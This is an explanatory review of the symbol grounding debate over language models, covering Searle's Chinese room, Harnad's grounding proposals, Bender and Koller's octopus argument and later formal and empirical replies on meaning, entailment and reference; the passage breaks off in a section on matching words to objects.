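# Can Language Models Learn Meaning from Text Alone? The Symbol Grounding Critiques and Their Predictions, 2020–2025

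## What is the symbol grounding problem, and why was it raised against language models?

A language model is a computer program that estimates, from the text so far, how probable each possible next piece of text is. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to do this from enormous collections of human writing. Since 2020 several critics have argued that a system that learns only from text can pick up the form of language but not its meaning, and therefore cannot understand what it reads or writes. Their argument derives from the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named in 1990. The problem is how symbols can mean anything to a system that can define them only with other symbols.

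Form is the observable side of language, such as sounds, letters, or the bytes in a file. Reference is the relation between a word and what it picks out in the world, as "cat" picks out cats. Grounding is whatever connects a symbol, or a state inside a machine, to what it is about. Researchers use "meaning" in different ways. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, the computational linguists whose 2020 paper made the case against language models, use it for the relation between a linguistic form and something outside language. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, reserves it for whole propositions, so "the cat is on the mat" has a meaning, but "cat" has only a referent.

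### How a model learns from text

Engineers first split the training text into tokens, which are words, parts of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and uses the vectors of the preceding tokens to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the correct token becomes slightly more probable in that context and the others slightly less. This lowers the sum of −log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) over all positions t in the text, which would reach zero only if the model gave every actual next token a probability of 1. Nobody has to label the data by hand, because the correct answer is always the next token in the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) report in *The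 Vector Grounding Problem* that GPT-3 and PaLM, two models of the early 2020s, each have more than 100 billion parameters and were trained on hundreds of billions of words.

The usual argument that predicting tokens can teach a model what words mean rests on the distributional hypothesis, which the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth put forward in the 1950s. It holds that one can infer a word's meaning from the words that appear around it. "Doctor" and "nurse" both appear near "ward", "patient" and "night shift", so a model predicts the neighbours of either word best if it gives the two similar vectors. The study of meaning through such patterns is called distributional semantics. The distance between two of its vectors reflects how similarly people use the words, so the vectors are not arbitrary labels, as the symbols in older AI programs were. The critics accept all this, but they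 deny that knowing which words are used alike ever tells a system what any of the words refers to.

A model trained only to predict text continues whatever it is given, which makes it an erratic assistant. Developers therefore add post-training, which is further training on signals such as people's ratings of the model's answers or automatic rewards for correct ones. In a later blog post on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say this stage aims for helpfulness, harmlessness and factual accuracy. Ratings and rewards carry information about which answers are right, so a post-trained chatbot is no longer purely a product of text prediction. Bender and Koller's argument was about a text-only model, trained without images, human ratings, rewards or tools. Everyday use of the term "LLM" has since broadened. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a recent textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues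 (2026), also applies it to systems that process images, computer code and commands to other software.

### Searle's Chinese room

Doubts about machines that handle words well are much older than today's language models. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle examined programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story never mentions whether he ate the hamburger, but a program of this kind could answer that he didn't, because it stored a description of what people know about restaurants. Searle objected to strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands the story. He accepted what he called weak AI, the view that such programs are tools for studying the mind.

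Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching it to the first by the shapes of the characters, and then a third, with more rules for which shapes to hand back in response. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he hands back answers. Even if the rules become so good that his answers are "absolutely indistinguishable from those of native Chinese speakers", he still understands no Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either. He concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for intentionality, the philosophers' term for the way thoughts are about things.

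The best-known objection to Searle's Chinese room argument is the systems reply, which says that the man is only one component and that the whole system, including the rulebook and the stored characters, is what understands. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and characters and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still understand no Chinese. A defender may respond that his head now holds two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replies that the English system knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which shapes follow which. This reply is less decisive than he suggests. He accuses his opponents of begging the question when they infer understanding from good answers, but he himself assumes that there can be no understanding in the man's head unless the man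 has it, which is exactly what the defender denies.

### The Chinese–Chinese dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, accepted Searle's conclusion that running a program is not enough to produce understanding. He argued that the symbols in a computer, like the words in a book, have meaning only because people interpret them. He called such meaning parasitic and asked what it would take for a system's symbols to have meaning intrinsically.

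Harnad illustrates the problem by imagining someone who has to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every string of unknown characters they look up leads to more unknown characters, without end. Harnad thought this would be difficult but possible for someone learning Chinese as a second language, since people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar by drawing on a first language and experience of the world. He thought it would be impossible to learn Chinese this way as a first language, which is the situation of a machine that has only symbols. A footnote adds that it would be just as impossible with the whole of Chinese literature and anything else that can be put into symbols. Harnad wrote this three decades before GPT-3, and it fairly describes how a text-only model learns.

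Harnad also proposed solving the problem by tying an elementary set of symbols to perception. The system would first form iconic representations, which are internal copies of the patterns that objects produce on the senses. By comparing these copies, it could tell two horses apart or judge how alike they are, but it could not recognise a horse as a horse, because the copies are too numerous and blend into those of mules and donkeys. Recognition requires categorical representations, which keep only the features that reliably separate members of a category from things the system might confuse with them. Harnad suggested that a neural network, an adjustable web of simple units, could learn these features from examples and corrections. The name "horse" is then attached to the output of a horse detector, and "stripes" to the output of a stripe detector. New words can be grounded by defining them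 with words that are already grounded. For example, someone who had never seen a zebra could recognise one at first sight from the definition "horse & stripes". Harnad did not insist that "horse" in particular is elementary, only that some set of words must be tied directly to the senses.

Harnad and colleagues later treated dictionaries as networks in which an arrow runs from each defining word to the word it defines. They looked for the smallest set of words from which all the others could be reached by definition, which is the smallest set whose removal leaves no circular chains. Harnad puts its size at about 1,000 words. Any one dictionary has many such sets, and he warns against treating the number as a guide to raising a child, who will need much more contact with the world than this minimum.

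### From symbols to vectors

The symbol grounding problem does not obviously apply to language models. Harnad raised it in 1990 against symbolic AI, in which programmers wrote explicit rules for manipulating symbols based on their shape. LLMs are neural networks, and Harnad even listed escaping the grounding problem among the strengths of neural networks, as long as they are not meant to be symbol systems.

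In Harnad's scheme, the network could connect names to things because its inputs came from the senses. A text-only model receives only the contents of the dictionary. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore pose the "vector grounding problem": if all of a model's vectors derive from text, what makes any of them about dogs or rainstorms rather than patterns in word use? *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) agrees that the old problem has a close analogue for models that learn only from text. It adds that people often combine several complaints when they say "LLMs do not understand": that the models' words lack reference, that form alone cannot teach meaning, and that the models have no communicative intentions.

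Coelho Mollo and Millière think the problem can be solved. They distinguish five things that writers have called grounding, including the sensorimotor kind that Harnad requires. They take the problem to be about referential grounding, which is how an internal state connects to what it represents. They argue that some LLMs can have referential grounding without a body or a camera, but say explicitly that they are not claiming such models understand anything.

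Harnad disagrees, because he distinguishes two ways of learning a category. A castaway on an island of unfamiliar mushrooms can learn which are edible by trial and error, getting sick from the wrong ones. This is direct grounding. Somebody who already knows could instead describe the edible ones, which is indirect grounding, but this works only if the castaway already knows what the words in the description refer to. The source of the description doesn't need any grounding of its own, so it could be a textbook or ChatGPT. On this view, an LLM can teach a person what a new word refers to but has neither kind of grounding itself, because it has no direct grounding and indirect grounding depends on that.

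ChatGPT's abilities nevertheless surprised Harnad, who offers some untested hunches about why it performs so well without understanding. One is that very large bodies of text may have a structure, too large for any human reader to notice, that in some way mirrors what the propositions describe. Another is that networks that learn categories from words may push their internal representations of those categories apart, as people do when they learn to see a difference. A third draws on the linguist Noam Chomsky's suggestion that the universal rules of grammar are limits on what people can think. If so, text written by people would reflect those limits.

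In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue that LLMs circumvent the symbol grounding problem, rather than solve it, by using content that people have already grounded. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad (2025) agrees that the grounding is missing and calls this workaround cheating with "a superhuman database of crib notes".

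### Denying understanding and predicting failure

Searle's argument starts from a program whose answers nobody can tell from a native speaker's, and it contains no prediction about machines. Test scores therefore don't count for or against his conclusion, since a chatbot that converses flawlessly is the case he described and one that makes mistakes is just a worse program.

A critic who says that an ungrounded system cannot learn a particular task can be proved wrong by the system's performance, a risk Searle avoided. The claim usually rests on two premises: that the system does not understand, and that the task requires understanding. If the system then performs the task, at least one premise is false, but success alone does not show which. Admirers of the system will reject the first premise, but the critic can reject the second instead and adopt Searle's position, which no further evidence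 about performance can refute. To be worth scoring, the critic's forecast must also specify a date, a kind of system and a task whose outcome anyone can observe. Floridi and colleagues, for instance, hold that hallucinations, outputs that a well-informed person could not have drawn from reliable sources, are intrinsic to how LLMs work. This implies that errors will persist, but without a rate or task it is hard to see what result would refute it.

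Harnad made both sorts of claim in footnotes to his 1990 paper. In one, he wrote that grounding is a problem for models of human cognition, "not for AI in general", because engineers who get all the performance they want from symbols alone don't also need intrinsic meaning. In another, he expected performance to suffer. He observed that programs built on stored knowledge would answer sensibly for a while and then make a glaring mistake, such as not knowing that a telephone is still there after its user hangs up and leaves the room. He attributed these failures to the lack of grounding and thought that adding more symbols would not fix them.

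Harnad later tied the point to the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its conversation can pass for a person's. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, separates a purely verbal version, T2, which a pen-pal could take, from a robotic version, T3, in which the machine must also deal with the things its words are about. He regards T3 as the proper target because Searle's argument defeats T2. He also doubted that a computer alone would do well at T2. Harnad (2008), in *The Annotation Game*, asked whether its conversation would break down under close questioning about the practical details of seeing, touching and handling things. He wrote that such exchanges were "not even likely to give a good showing", however rich the database the machine had in advance. He set no deadline or pass mark for this forecast, but it is about the machine's behaviour.

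In 2025 Harnad wrote that LLMs pass T2. By his own earlier standard, passing means that nobody could tell the machine from a person over a lifetime of correspondence. No chatbot has been around long enough for that, so the claim is his judgement and not a test result. It is still a large concession, given his 2008 forecast. He no longer thinks that conversation of this quality requires grounding, but he holds as firmly as in 1990 that the machine is not grounded.

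## How does the octopus argument work?

By 2020 Bender was tired of arguing on Twitter with people who insisted that language models understand language. She told Quanta Magazine (2025) that Koller suggested ending the dispute by writing a peer-reviewed version of her side. "It did not put an end to it," she added, and in 2026 van Duijn and colleagues still called the field "deeply divided."

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on form has "a priori no way to learn ...". They had in mind models such as BERT and GPT-2, which were improving fast on tests that seem to require understanding. But "a priori" means that the argument rests on reasoning alone, so it should hold for any later model that learns only by predicting text, however large.

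### Meaning and communicative intent

People speak for a purpose, such as to inform someone, to ask for something or to be sociable. Bender and Koller call this purpose the communicative intent. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents. M contains every pair (e, i) where a speaker can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. Understanding is recovering i from e. Intents are about things outside language, which may be physical, like a window, or abstract, like a bank account.

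An expression's conventional meaning is what stays the same across all its uses. A further relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression e with its conventional meaning s. Linguists disagree about what s is, and the paper doesn't choose between their accounts. It requires only that s have an interpretation, such as a way to check whether s is true in a model of the world.

C pairs the sentence "The window is open" with one s, roughly the condition that the window in question is not shut, which anyone there could check by looking. M pairs it with many intents. A shivering host may say it to get a guest to close the window, or someone may say it over the phone to tell a friend who has lost the key how to get in. The guest recovers s from the words, then works out the intent i from the room's temperature and the host's expression. By this standard, a fluent reader who finds the sentence on a scrap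 of paper does not fully understand it, because they know C but not the situation. Bender and Koller argue that a text-only model cannot learn even C.

The argument has four steps:

1. Both M and C connect forms to something outside language.
2. To learn such a connection, a learner needs training data with enough information about which forms go with which outside things.
3. The training data of a text-only model consist of forms alone, which do not provide enough of that information.
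4. Therefore the model can learn neither M nor C.

A critic could reject the definition in step 1. The philosopher Gottlob Frege distinguished what an expression refers to from its sense, which is how it presents that thing. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that an LLM's internal representations can carry meaning if meaning includes sense as well as reference. Bender and Koller anticipated this kind of reply and answer that meaning cannot just be a relation between forms and some deeper layer of grammar, because that would ignore what language is for. They also deny that the vectors inside a network are meanings. In their view, the vectors lack the interpretation that s requires, and they cannot be intents because they are not enough to build, say, a coconut catapult.

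Step 3 is harder to defend. Bender and Koller accept that text reflects its writers' intents but deny that a learner could reconstruct those intents from it. Most of the paper's thought experiments are meant to make that denial plausible.

### The octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. Over time it learns to predict how B will answer A, and it notices that certain words occur in similar contexts and can often replace one another. One day O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Bender and Koller call this a weak form of the Turing test because A has no reason to suspect anything.

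At first A makes small talk. A and B used to exchange trivial news in the evenings, and these messages are mainly social. The replies only have to be coherent as text, so O may well pass as B.

Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks of it. O does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it could not build the catapult even if it had a way to build things underwater. It can only go by how B answered messages with similar wording. B often said "Cool idea, great job!" when A wrote about ropes and nails, so O sends that. A may be satisfied, but only because she assumes that anyone who writes English means something by it, and so reads into the reply an intent that O never had.

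Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help making a weapon, so praise is no longer an adequate reply. Bender and Koller say that O would fail the test at this point, provided A lived long enough to notice.

The bear example is a poor test of whether O knows what words mean. Bender and Koller note that a useful answer also takes reasoning and creative thinking, and that many fluent English speakers would have nothing useful to say about fighting a bear with sticks. A bad reply could therefore come from weak reasoning or a lack of experience, so they add two narrower thought experiments.

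### Java and the unlabelled photographs

In one thought experiment, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Someone then gives it a program and asks for the output. In a programming language, meaning is the relation that pairs each program with the function from its inputs to its outputs. The model has never had a compiler, compiled code, or sample inputs and outputs, so it has no record of what any program does when it runs.

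In the other, a model trains on English text and a very large collection of photographs, but nothing connects the two. The model must then look at a new picture and answer "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?", or hear that Kim said "What a cute dog!" and mark the part of the picture that is cute. It lacks only the information about which sentences go with which pictures, so this setup isolates step 3 better than the octopus does. The example also makes the weak point easier to see, which is that the patterns in the text and the photographs might be similar enough for a learner to match them up. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that text vectors can be mapped onto vectors from vision models, but whether a learner could find that mapping without paired examples is a separate question.

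Bender and Koller acknowledge that it seems unfair to test a model on tasks its training never prepared it for, and they even call the tests ridiculous. They say the interesting question is why the tasks are impossible, and they answer that the model's training lacks the necessary information.

Bender put a human reader in the octopus's place in a 2023 thought experiment, the opening of which is quoted in Observational Epidemiology's *trip to library* (2025). Someone who knows no Thai can use any book in the National Library of Thailand except those with illustrations or writing in another language. This rules out captioned pictures and bilingual dictionaries. But the reader still has a first language and a lifetime of experience, and Harnad thought these could make it possible to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. If he was right, the octopus is worse off than the reader.

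Bender and Koller also answer the common claim that children learn language just by listening to it. They cite a remark in an older study that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. In one experiment, English-learning infants learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds from brief sessions with a live speaker, but not from television or radio. In another, toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a word when the speaker was attending to the same object as they were, but not when the speaker was behind a screen. Bender and Koller conclude that children need this joint attention, and that we should not expect machines to learn meaning from form alone either.

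This is good evidence about children, but it doesn't show much about machines, which may learn in other ways. It also doesn't quite support the paper's argument. Television shows pictures along with speech, so the children who failed to learn from it had more than form. They lacked interaction, whereas the model in the photograph example lacks only the link between words and pictures.

### What the argument does not cover

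Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text, and they list several kinds of training data that fall outside their argument:

- Text paired with photographs or other sensory data, or with records of an interaction, such as where the listener was looking. A model could learn meaning from these to the extent that the data represent the speaker's intent.
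- Reading tests with labels, such as pairs of sentences marked to show whether one follows from the other. The labels specify relations of meaning, and a good enough network might learn some aspects of meaning from them.
- Cues such as "tl;dr", which people use to make a model summarise a text. The paper leaves open whether these count as more than form.
- Code that includes unit tests, which are short checks that a function returns the right output for a given input. The paper concedes that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these, but only if its developer had equipped it to identify and interpret them.

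These exclusions make the argument easier to defend but much narrower. They seem to exclude most current chatbots, because of their post-training. Koller (2026) nevertheless maintains, in the lecture abstract *LLMs for language and reasoning*, that the way LLMs such as ChatGPT are trained cannot in principle lead to "human-level language understanding". He may be right, since human-level understanding requires more than learning some meaning, but the 2020 argument cannot establish his claim for a model that has learned from more than text.

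### From having no meaning to failing a test

The paper concludes that a text-only model has not learned meaning and that it "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". In slides for a later lecture, Bender connects the two conclusions, saying that O did not learn to communicate successfully because it did not learn meaning.

Searle's Chinese room gives perfect answers without understanding, so a lack of understanding does not automatically lead to failure. Bender and Koller point out that their case is different, because the process that builds a language model has access only to form. Whoever wrote Searle's rulebook could have drawn on everything they knew about restaurants, while O has to work out its own rules from the messages. This is a reason to think O might fail where the room succeeds, but it doesn't show that O must.

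The judge in this test sees only text. To pass, O has to learn which replies someone like B would give to which messages, and this is a relation between forms. The definitions of M and C do not imply that such a relation is unlearnable. The conclusion about performance therefore needs the extra premise that the text leaves out something O needs to choose the right words, and that O cannot infer it from the rest. Whether this is true depends on what is in the text and how well the learner generalises, not on how meaning is defined.

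Bender and Koller come closest to defending this premise when they discuss the objection that a model might learn enough from a vast amount of text. They reply that the amount is irrelevant, since O can listen for as long as it likes. This is a fair reply for the conclusion about meaning, because more text will not help if text contains no information about what words refer to. But the amount does matter for the conclusion about performance, because a longer record covers more of the situations A might bring up.

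They then ask whether O could go on producing plausible replies without learning meaning. They answer that people constantly form new intents about a changing world, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This might earn high scores on tests where nobody expects perfection, they say, but it would not amount to human-like understanding. The argument overlooks the possibility that O could learn a rule. Someone who has learned column addition from worked examples can do any of infinitely many sums they have never seen. O would have to memorise everything only if no rule learnable from text gave suitable replies to new messages, which is what the extra premise was supposed to establish.

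The paper also describes a result that would count against its argument. Some translation programs learn from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated sentences. Bender and Koller write that if these programs became as accurate as those trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggest that it might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. That reply is legitimate, but someone who gave it for every task would hold Searle's position and make no prediction about performance.

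Bender and Koller also seem to have differed over how much the prediction mattered. Julian Michael's *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), a long blog post about the paper, records some of their messages from the conference's online chat. Koller wrote that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" a learner that has had only form. Bender wrote that the point was really what was missing from O's input, not whether O could fool A. Michael sides with Bender's reading and treats the octopus as an illustration, not a test to run. He adds that if the conclusion about performance is only that there is some test the model would fail, it is very weak, because passing any particular test cannot refute it.

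Bender and Koller also make more specific predictions that anyone can check. They had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals" five times, and it never answered eight. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM". They make similarly checkable predictions about running Java programs and answering questions about photographs.

### How much can a learner infer from text?

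Michael had Bender correct a draft of his post, which he described to Quanta Magazine years later as a "takedown". One of his main objections is that learning systems often infer things that never appear in their data. He gives the example of a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes over time and influences what an observer sees. Suppose the state is the weather and the only data are a record of whether a neighbour carried an umbrella each day. From this record, a program can infer that there are two kinds of day, how often one follows the other and how likely the umbrella is on each. It cannot determine which kind is rainy, but a single label would be enough to identify it. Michael admits that the program has an advantage because its designer has already specified what sort of hidden structure to look for.

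Michael applies the same idea to an octopus that has learned about colour words underwater. It knows where each one falls on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, but not what any of those words mean. It then comes ashore, and A shows it examples of light and dark, warm and cool, and so on. It can now pick out lavender, although nobody has shown it anything lavender. Michael concludes that it learned the word's meaning partly underwater and partly on land.

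Bender conceded part of this in the chat. She wrote that the patterns of language contain a lot of information, so a learner with a "toe hold" in the world could in principle get a long way by combining the two. Michael notes that getting a long way may not mean learning a lot of meaning. But if the toehold can be small, the paper's conclusion weakens to the claim that text cannot supply all of meaning, and its conclusion about performance loses much of its support. The missing part might be just the link between the octopus's colour scales and things it can see, which a judge who sees only text cannot check.

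Some philosophers go further and argue that structure itself can provide grounding. On this view, a model's internal states could represent things in the world because the relations among the states match the relations among the things. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) observes that some writers have turned to such correspondences because they seem to answer the octopus argument. The answer works only if a system can represent things it has had no causal contact with, and defenders of the octopus argument can deny that this is possible.

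Michael also challenges the paper's claim about unit tests. Java programmers often write a line beginning "assertEquals(f(x),", followed by the value that f should return for the input x. A model learning to predict the next token will do best here if it can work out that value. The developer doesn't have to teach it what a unit test is, because evaluating f is part of predicting the text. This is a strong objection to the Java example, since ordinary code contains some of the information the example was meant to withhold. Michael cautions, however, that if programmers are systematically biased in which outputs they test against, a model may be unable to tell those biases apart from the actual rules of Java.

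He is also unconvinced by the evidence from GPT-2. The octopus was tested on what it had learned to do, which was to imitate B, but GPT-2 learned to continue web pages and was tested on answering sums correctly. A wrong answer may show only that the prompt didn't call for the right one. Bender and Koller had tried to allow for this in the bear example by writing a prompt in which a survivalist is about to give advice, but GPT-2's advice was still useless. This supports their case against GPT-2, but one model's failure does not show that every text-only model must fail.

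*Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024), a short paper about teaching the debate to undergraduates, compares the octopus to early astronomers, who watched lights move across the sky without knowing why. Many theories fitted what they saw. Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler theory when all else is equal, can help choose between them, and O could likewise look for the simplest account of island life that explains the messages. Guerzhoy thinks Bender and Koller overlooked this kind of built-in preference, called an inductive bias. He blames the oversight for their prediction about arithmetic, which he says later models proved wrong.

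The comparison is a stronger objection to the conclusion about performance than to the one about meaning, because astronomers could at least see the stars that their theories were about. O might find a simple theory that predicts every message and still have no idea that "coconut" refers to coconuts. Guerzhoy invites students to look for ways around this problem. O could compare the messages with the tides, which it shares with the islanders, although this would give it more than form. Even without the tides, a conversation about physics might contain recognisable constants such as π, which could give O a starting point within the text itself.

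### Is failing the test evidence of anything?

Sugawara and Tsugita (2023), in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, accept that grounding matters for understanding but argue that the octopus test is a bad way to detect it. They say it is unclear what the test measures, because understanding takes many forms and someone who converses badly may still understand. They also object that a system could understand the language without passing for a human.

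Both points are correct, but they matter less to the main argument than Sugawara and Tsugita suggest. Sugawara and Tsugita describe Bender and Koller as inferring from O's failure in the test that it lacks understanding. As Michael had already pointed out, Bender and Koller reason in the other direction, from the premise that O has not learned meaning to the prediction that it will fail. The objections do apply to Bender and Koller's claim that GPT-2 gives useless advice about the bear because it does not know what the sentences mean, since the advice could have other explanations.

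Sugawara and Tsugita raise a stronger objection to the prediction, which is that nobody has proved there is a situation in which O must fail. A model might have learned good advice about bears from the web, and O might reply sensibly whatever A says. Even if O failed, a human in B's place might fail too. Bender's remark that fooling A was never really the point defends the conclusion about meaning against this objection, but not the prediction.

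## Can meaning be recovered from text in principle?

Bender and Koller's argument depends on the claim that text contains too little information for a learner to work out what words mean. Researchers have never agreed about this. Van Duijn and colleagues report that in a 2022 survey of people who work on language processing, about half thought a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021), in a section of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, found it far from obvious that such models could ever understand language, but knew of no definitive reason why the models couldn't.

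Some replies to Bender and Koller are mathematical proofs about whether text determines one precisely defined aspect of meaning. Philosophers have mostly asked instead whether meaning requires the information that text lacks.

### Learning a language from assertions

Michael's objection to the Java example was that ordinary code contains unit tests, which reveal some of what programs do. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked whether such clues could ever be enough. They gave the learner more help than any real collection of code would. For any two expressions e and e′ and any context κ, meaning the code before and after them, the learner can ask an oracle, an imaginary source of correct answers, whether the expressions have the same value. The oracle returns 1 if they do and 0 if they don't, but never reveals the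 values themselves. In real code, a line such as "assert x == 3" carries similar information, because programmers usually write assertions they expect to hold.

The learner's task is to emulate the language. It must turn each expression e into a representation μ(e), and it may ask the oracle any finite number of questions along the way. A separate program δ, which cannot consult the oracle, must then work out from the two representations and the context whether the expressions have the same value there. If ⟦e | κ⟧ stands for the value of e in context κ, the requirement is:

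δ(μ(e), μ(e′) | κ) is true exactly when ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧.

The same μ and δ must work for every language that the learner might face.

Merrill and colleagues proved that this is possible when the languages are strongly transparent, meaning that an expression has the same value wherever it can occur, as in simple arithmetic, where "2+6" is always 8. The learner checks all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, using the oracle to find one with the same value as e. It then stores that string's position in the list. The search stops at "8" for both "2+6" and "5+3", so both expressions get the same number. The search always ends because the list eventually reaches e itself.

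Variables break strong transparency, because x may be 2 in one program and 5 in the next. To show that emulation can then be impossible, Merrill and colleagues built a family of tiny languages based on Python. Each language has a constant M, which the learner doesn't know and which may be infinite. One kind of program prints leq(), which is true when a given number n is less than M, and the other kind prints True. The learner has to work out for which n the two print the same value.

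Suppose the learner asks about n = 1, 10 and 1,000, and the oracle returns 1 each time. M might be infinite, in which case the two expressions always agree, or it might be 1,001, in which case they disagree from n = 1,001 onwards. For any finite set of questions, some finite M gives the same answers as an infinite one, so no procedure works for the whole family. Merrill and colleagues compare M to a cryptographic key, because anyone who has it can evaluate every program easily.

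The proof is correct, but the problem it identifies is not specific to text. A learner who could run these programs and see "True" for 1, 10 and 1,000 still could not determine M. Finitely many observations cannot settle infinitely many cases, even for a learner with eyes and hands. The standard is also strict, since emulation allows no mistakes. If n cannot exceed a million, the learner can find out all it needs about M in about 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range.

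Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages. They expect English to be harder than code, because the truth of an English sentence often depends on circumstances that the text doesn't record. They leave open what happens if the learner only has to be right most of the time. The theorem therefore implies that some learners must make errors, but it doesn't usefully limit what a language model can do.

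A learner that succeeded would not have learned meaning in Bender and Koller's sense either. It would learn that "2+6" and "5+3" have the same value, but it would store that value as a position in a list, which need not be related to the number eight.

### Reading entailment from probabilities

One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat", but not the other way round. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved that, under certain assumptions about speakers, whether one sentence entails another can be determined exactly from how often sentences follow one another.

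In their simplest case, speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe to be true. Then x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx), meaning that someone who has just said x is as likely to say y next as to repeat x.

A small example shows why. John has zero, one, two or three cats, with equal probability, and the language has only three sentences: "John has no cats" (N), "John has at least one cat" (A) and "John has at least two cats" (B). If he has one cat, a speaker can only say A. If he has two or three, the speaker says A or B with equal probability each time.

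- The probability of hearing B twice is ½ × ¼ = 1/8, and the probability of B followed by A is also 1/8. So B entails A.
- The probability of hearing A twice is ¼ + ½ × ¼ = 3/8, but the probability of A followed by B is only 1/8. So A does not entail B.

Somebody who had no idea what a cat is could reach both conclusions by counting.

People don't choose true sentences at random, so the main theorem assumes what Merrill and colleagues call Gricean speakers, after the philosopher Paul Grice. Such speakers try to be informative without wasting words. In a situation w, they produce a text z with probability proportional to exp(α·I(z; w) − c(z)). Here I(z; w) is how much z tells the listener about w, c(z) is the cost of saying it, such as its length, and α is how much weight the speaker gives to informing the listener. A sentence that repeats known information has a cost and no benefit, so it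 is rare. The test for entailment becomes

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$),

where $ marks the end of the text. Roughly, the equation holds when y is as redundant after x as it is after itself. In a later erratum, Merrill and colleagues noted that it can also hold when y almost contradicts x.

This answers the claim that form contains no usable information about meaning, provided that "meaning" includes entailment. But it assumes a model that knows every probability exactly. Merrill and colleagues estimated that someone who counted sentences would need about 10¹⁰ of them to apply the test to four-word sentences, roughly the number GPT-3 trained on, and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences. A language model may need fewer, because it can estimate the probability of a sentence it has never seen. In a simulation with three possible situations and a handful of utterances, a very simple model did better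 than raw counts. Merrill and colleagues still doubted that the neural models of 2022 would pass the test on real English. The equation depends on how likely people are to say the same sentence twice in a row, which happens so rarely that a model is barely penalized in training for estimating it badly.

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, then tested the equation on models ranging from the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters) to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. They used several collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment, the largest with 392,702 pairs. For each pair, they took the logarithm of both sides of the equation and subtracted the right from the left. According to the theory, pairs with entailment should score near zero and other pairs should score higher.

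They measured how often the score correctly ranked a random pair with entailment against a random pair without it, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. On the general collections, the models did better than guessing but far from perfectly, and models that predicted text better also ranked pairs better. But the ranking worked only in reverse, because sentences entailed by the preceding text scored higher than the others, not lower.

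To find out why, Merrill and colleagues searched books, news, reviews and other text for sentences that follow from the five sentences before them. Depending on the source, 0.24% to 1.88% of sentences did, whereas Gricean speakers should produce at most about 0.001%. About 44% of the examples repeated an earlier statement, and 36% gave a summary or conclusion. In one example, a reviewer complained that a beer came with a lemon in it, then added for emphasis that it was a lemon and not an orange. Merrill and colleagues found that repetition for the benefit of inattentive listeners does not explain the reversal. It might occur because speakers explain first and then conclude, but this account is incomplete. For sentences with "and" and "or", the original direction worked better.

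These results suggest that predicting text leads a model to track something close to entailment. They are weaker support for the 2022 theorem, which predicted the wrong direction on most of the material. The results may also arise because a sentence that follows from a passage often shares its topic and wording, and any decent language model will assign such a sentence a high probability. The comparison with a baseline that used only sentence length does not rule this out.

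Neither the theorem nor the experiment implies a limit on what text-only models can do. They also don't address reference, because entailment only relates sentences to each other. Consistently swapping the possible situations with one another would leave every entailment unchanged.

### Which word names which thing?

Suppose a learner reads messages in an unknown language and finds four nouns, ka, lo, mi and nu. Somebody tells it that they name a knife, a fork, a spoon and a cup, but not which word names which thing, so there are 24 possible ways to match them. The learner can count how many messages mention each pair of words. It also gets a record of how often people use each pair of things together, and the two sets of numbers agree perfectly.

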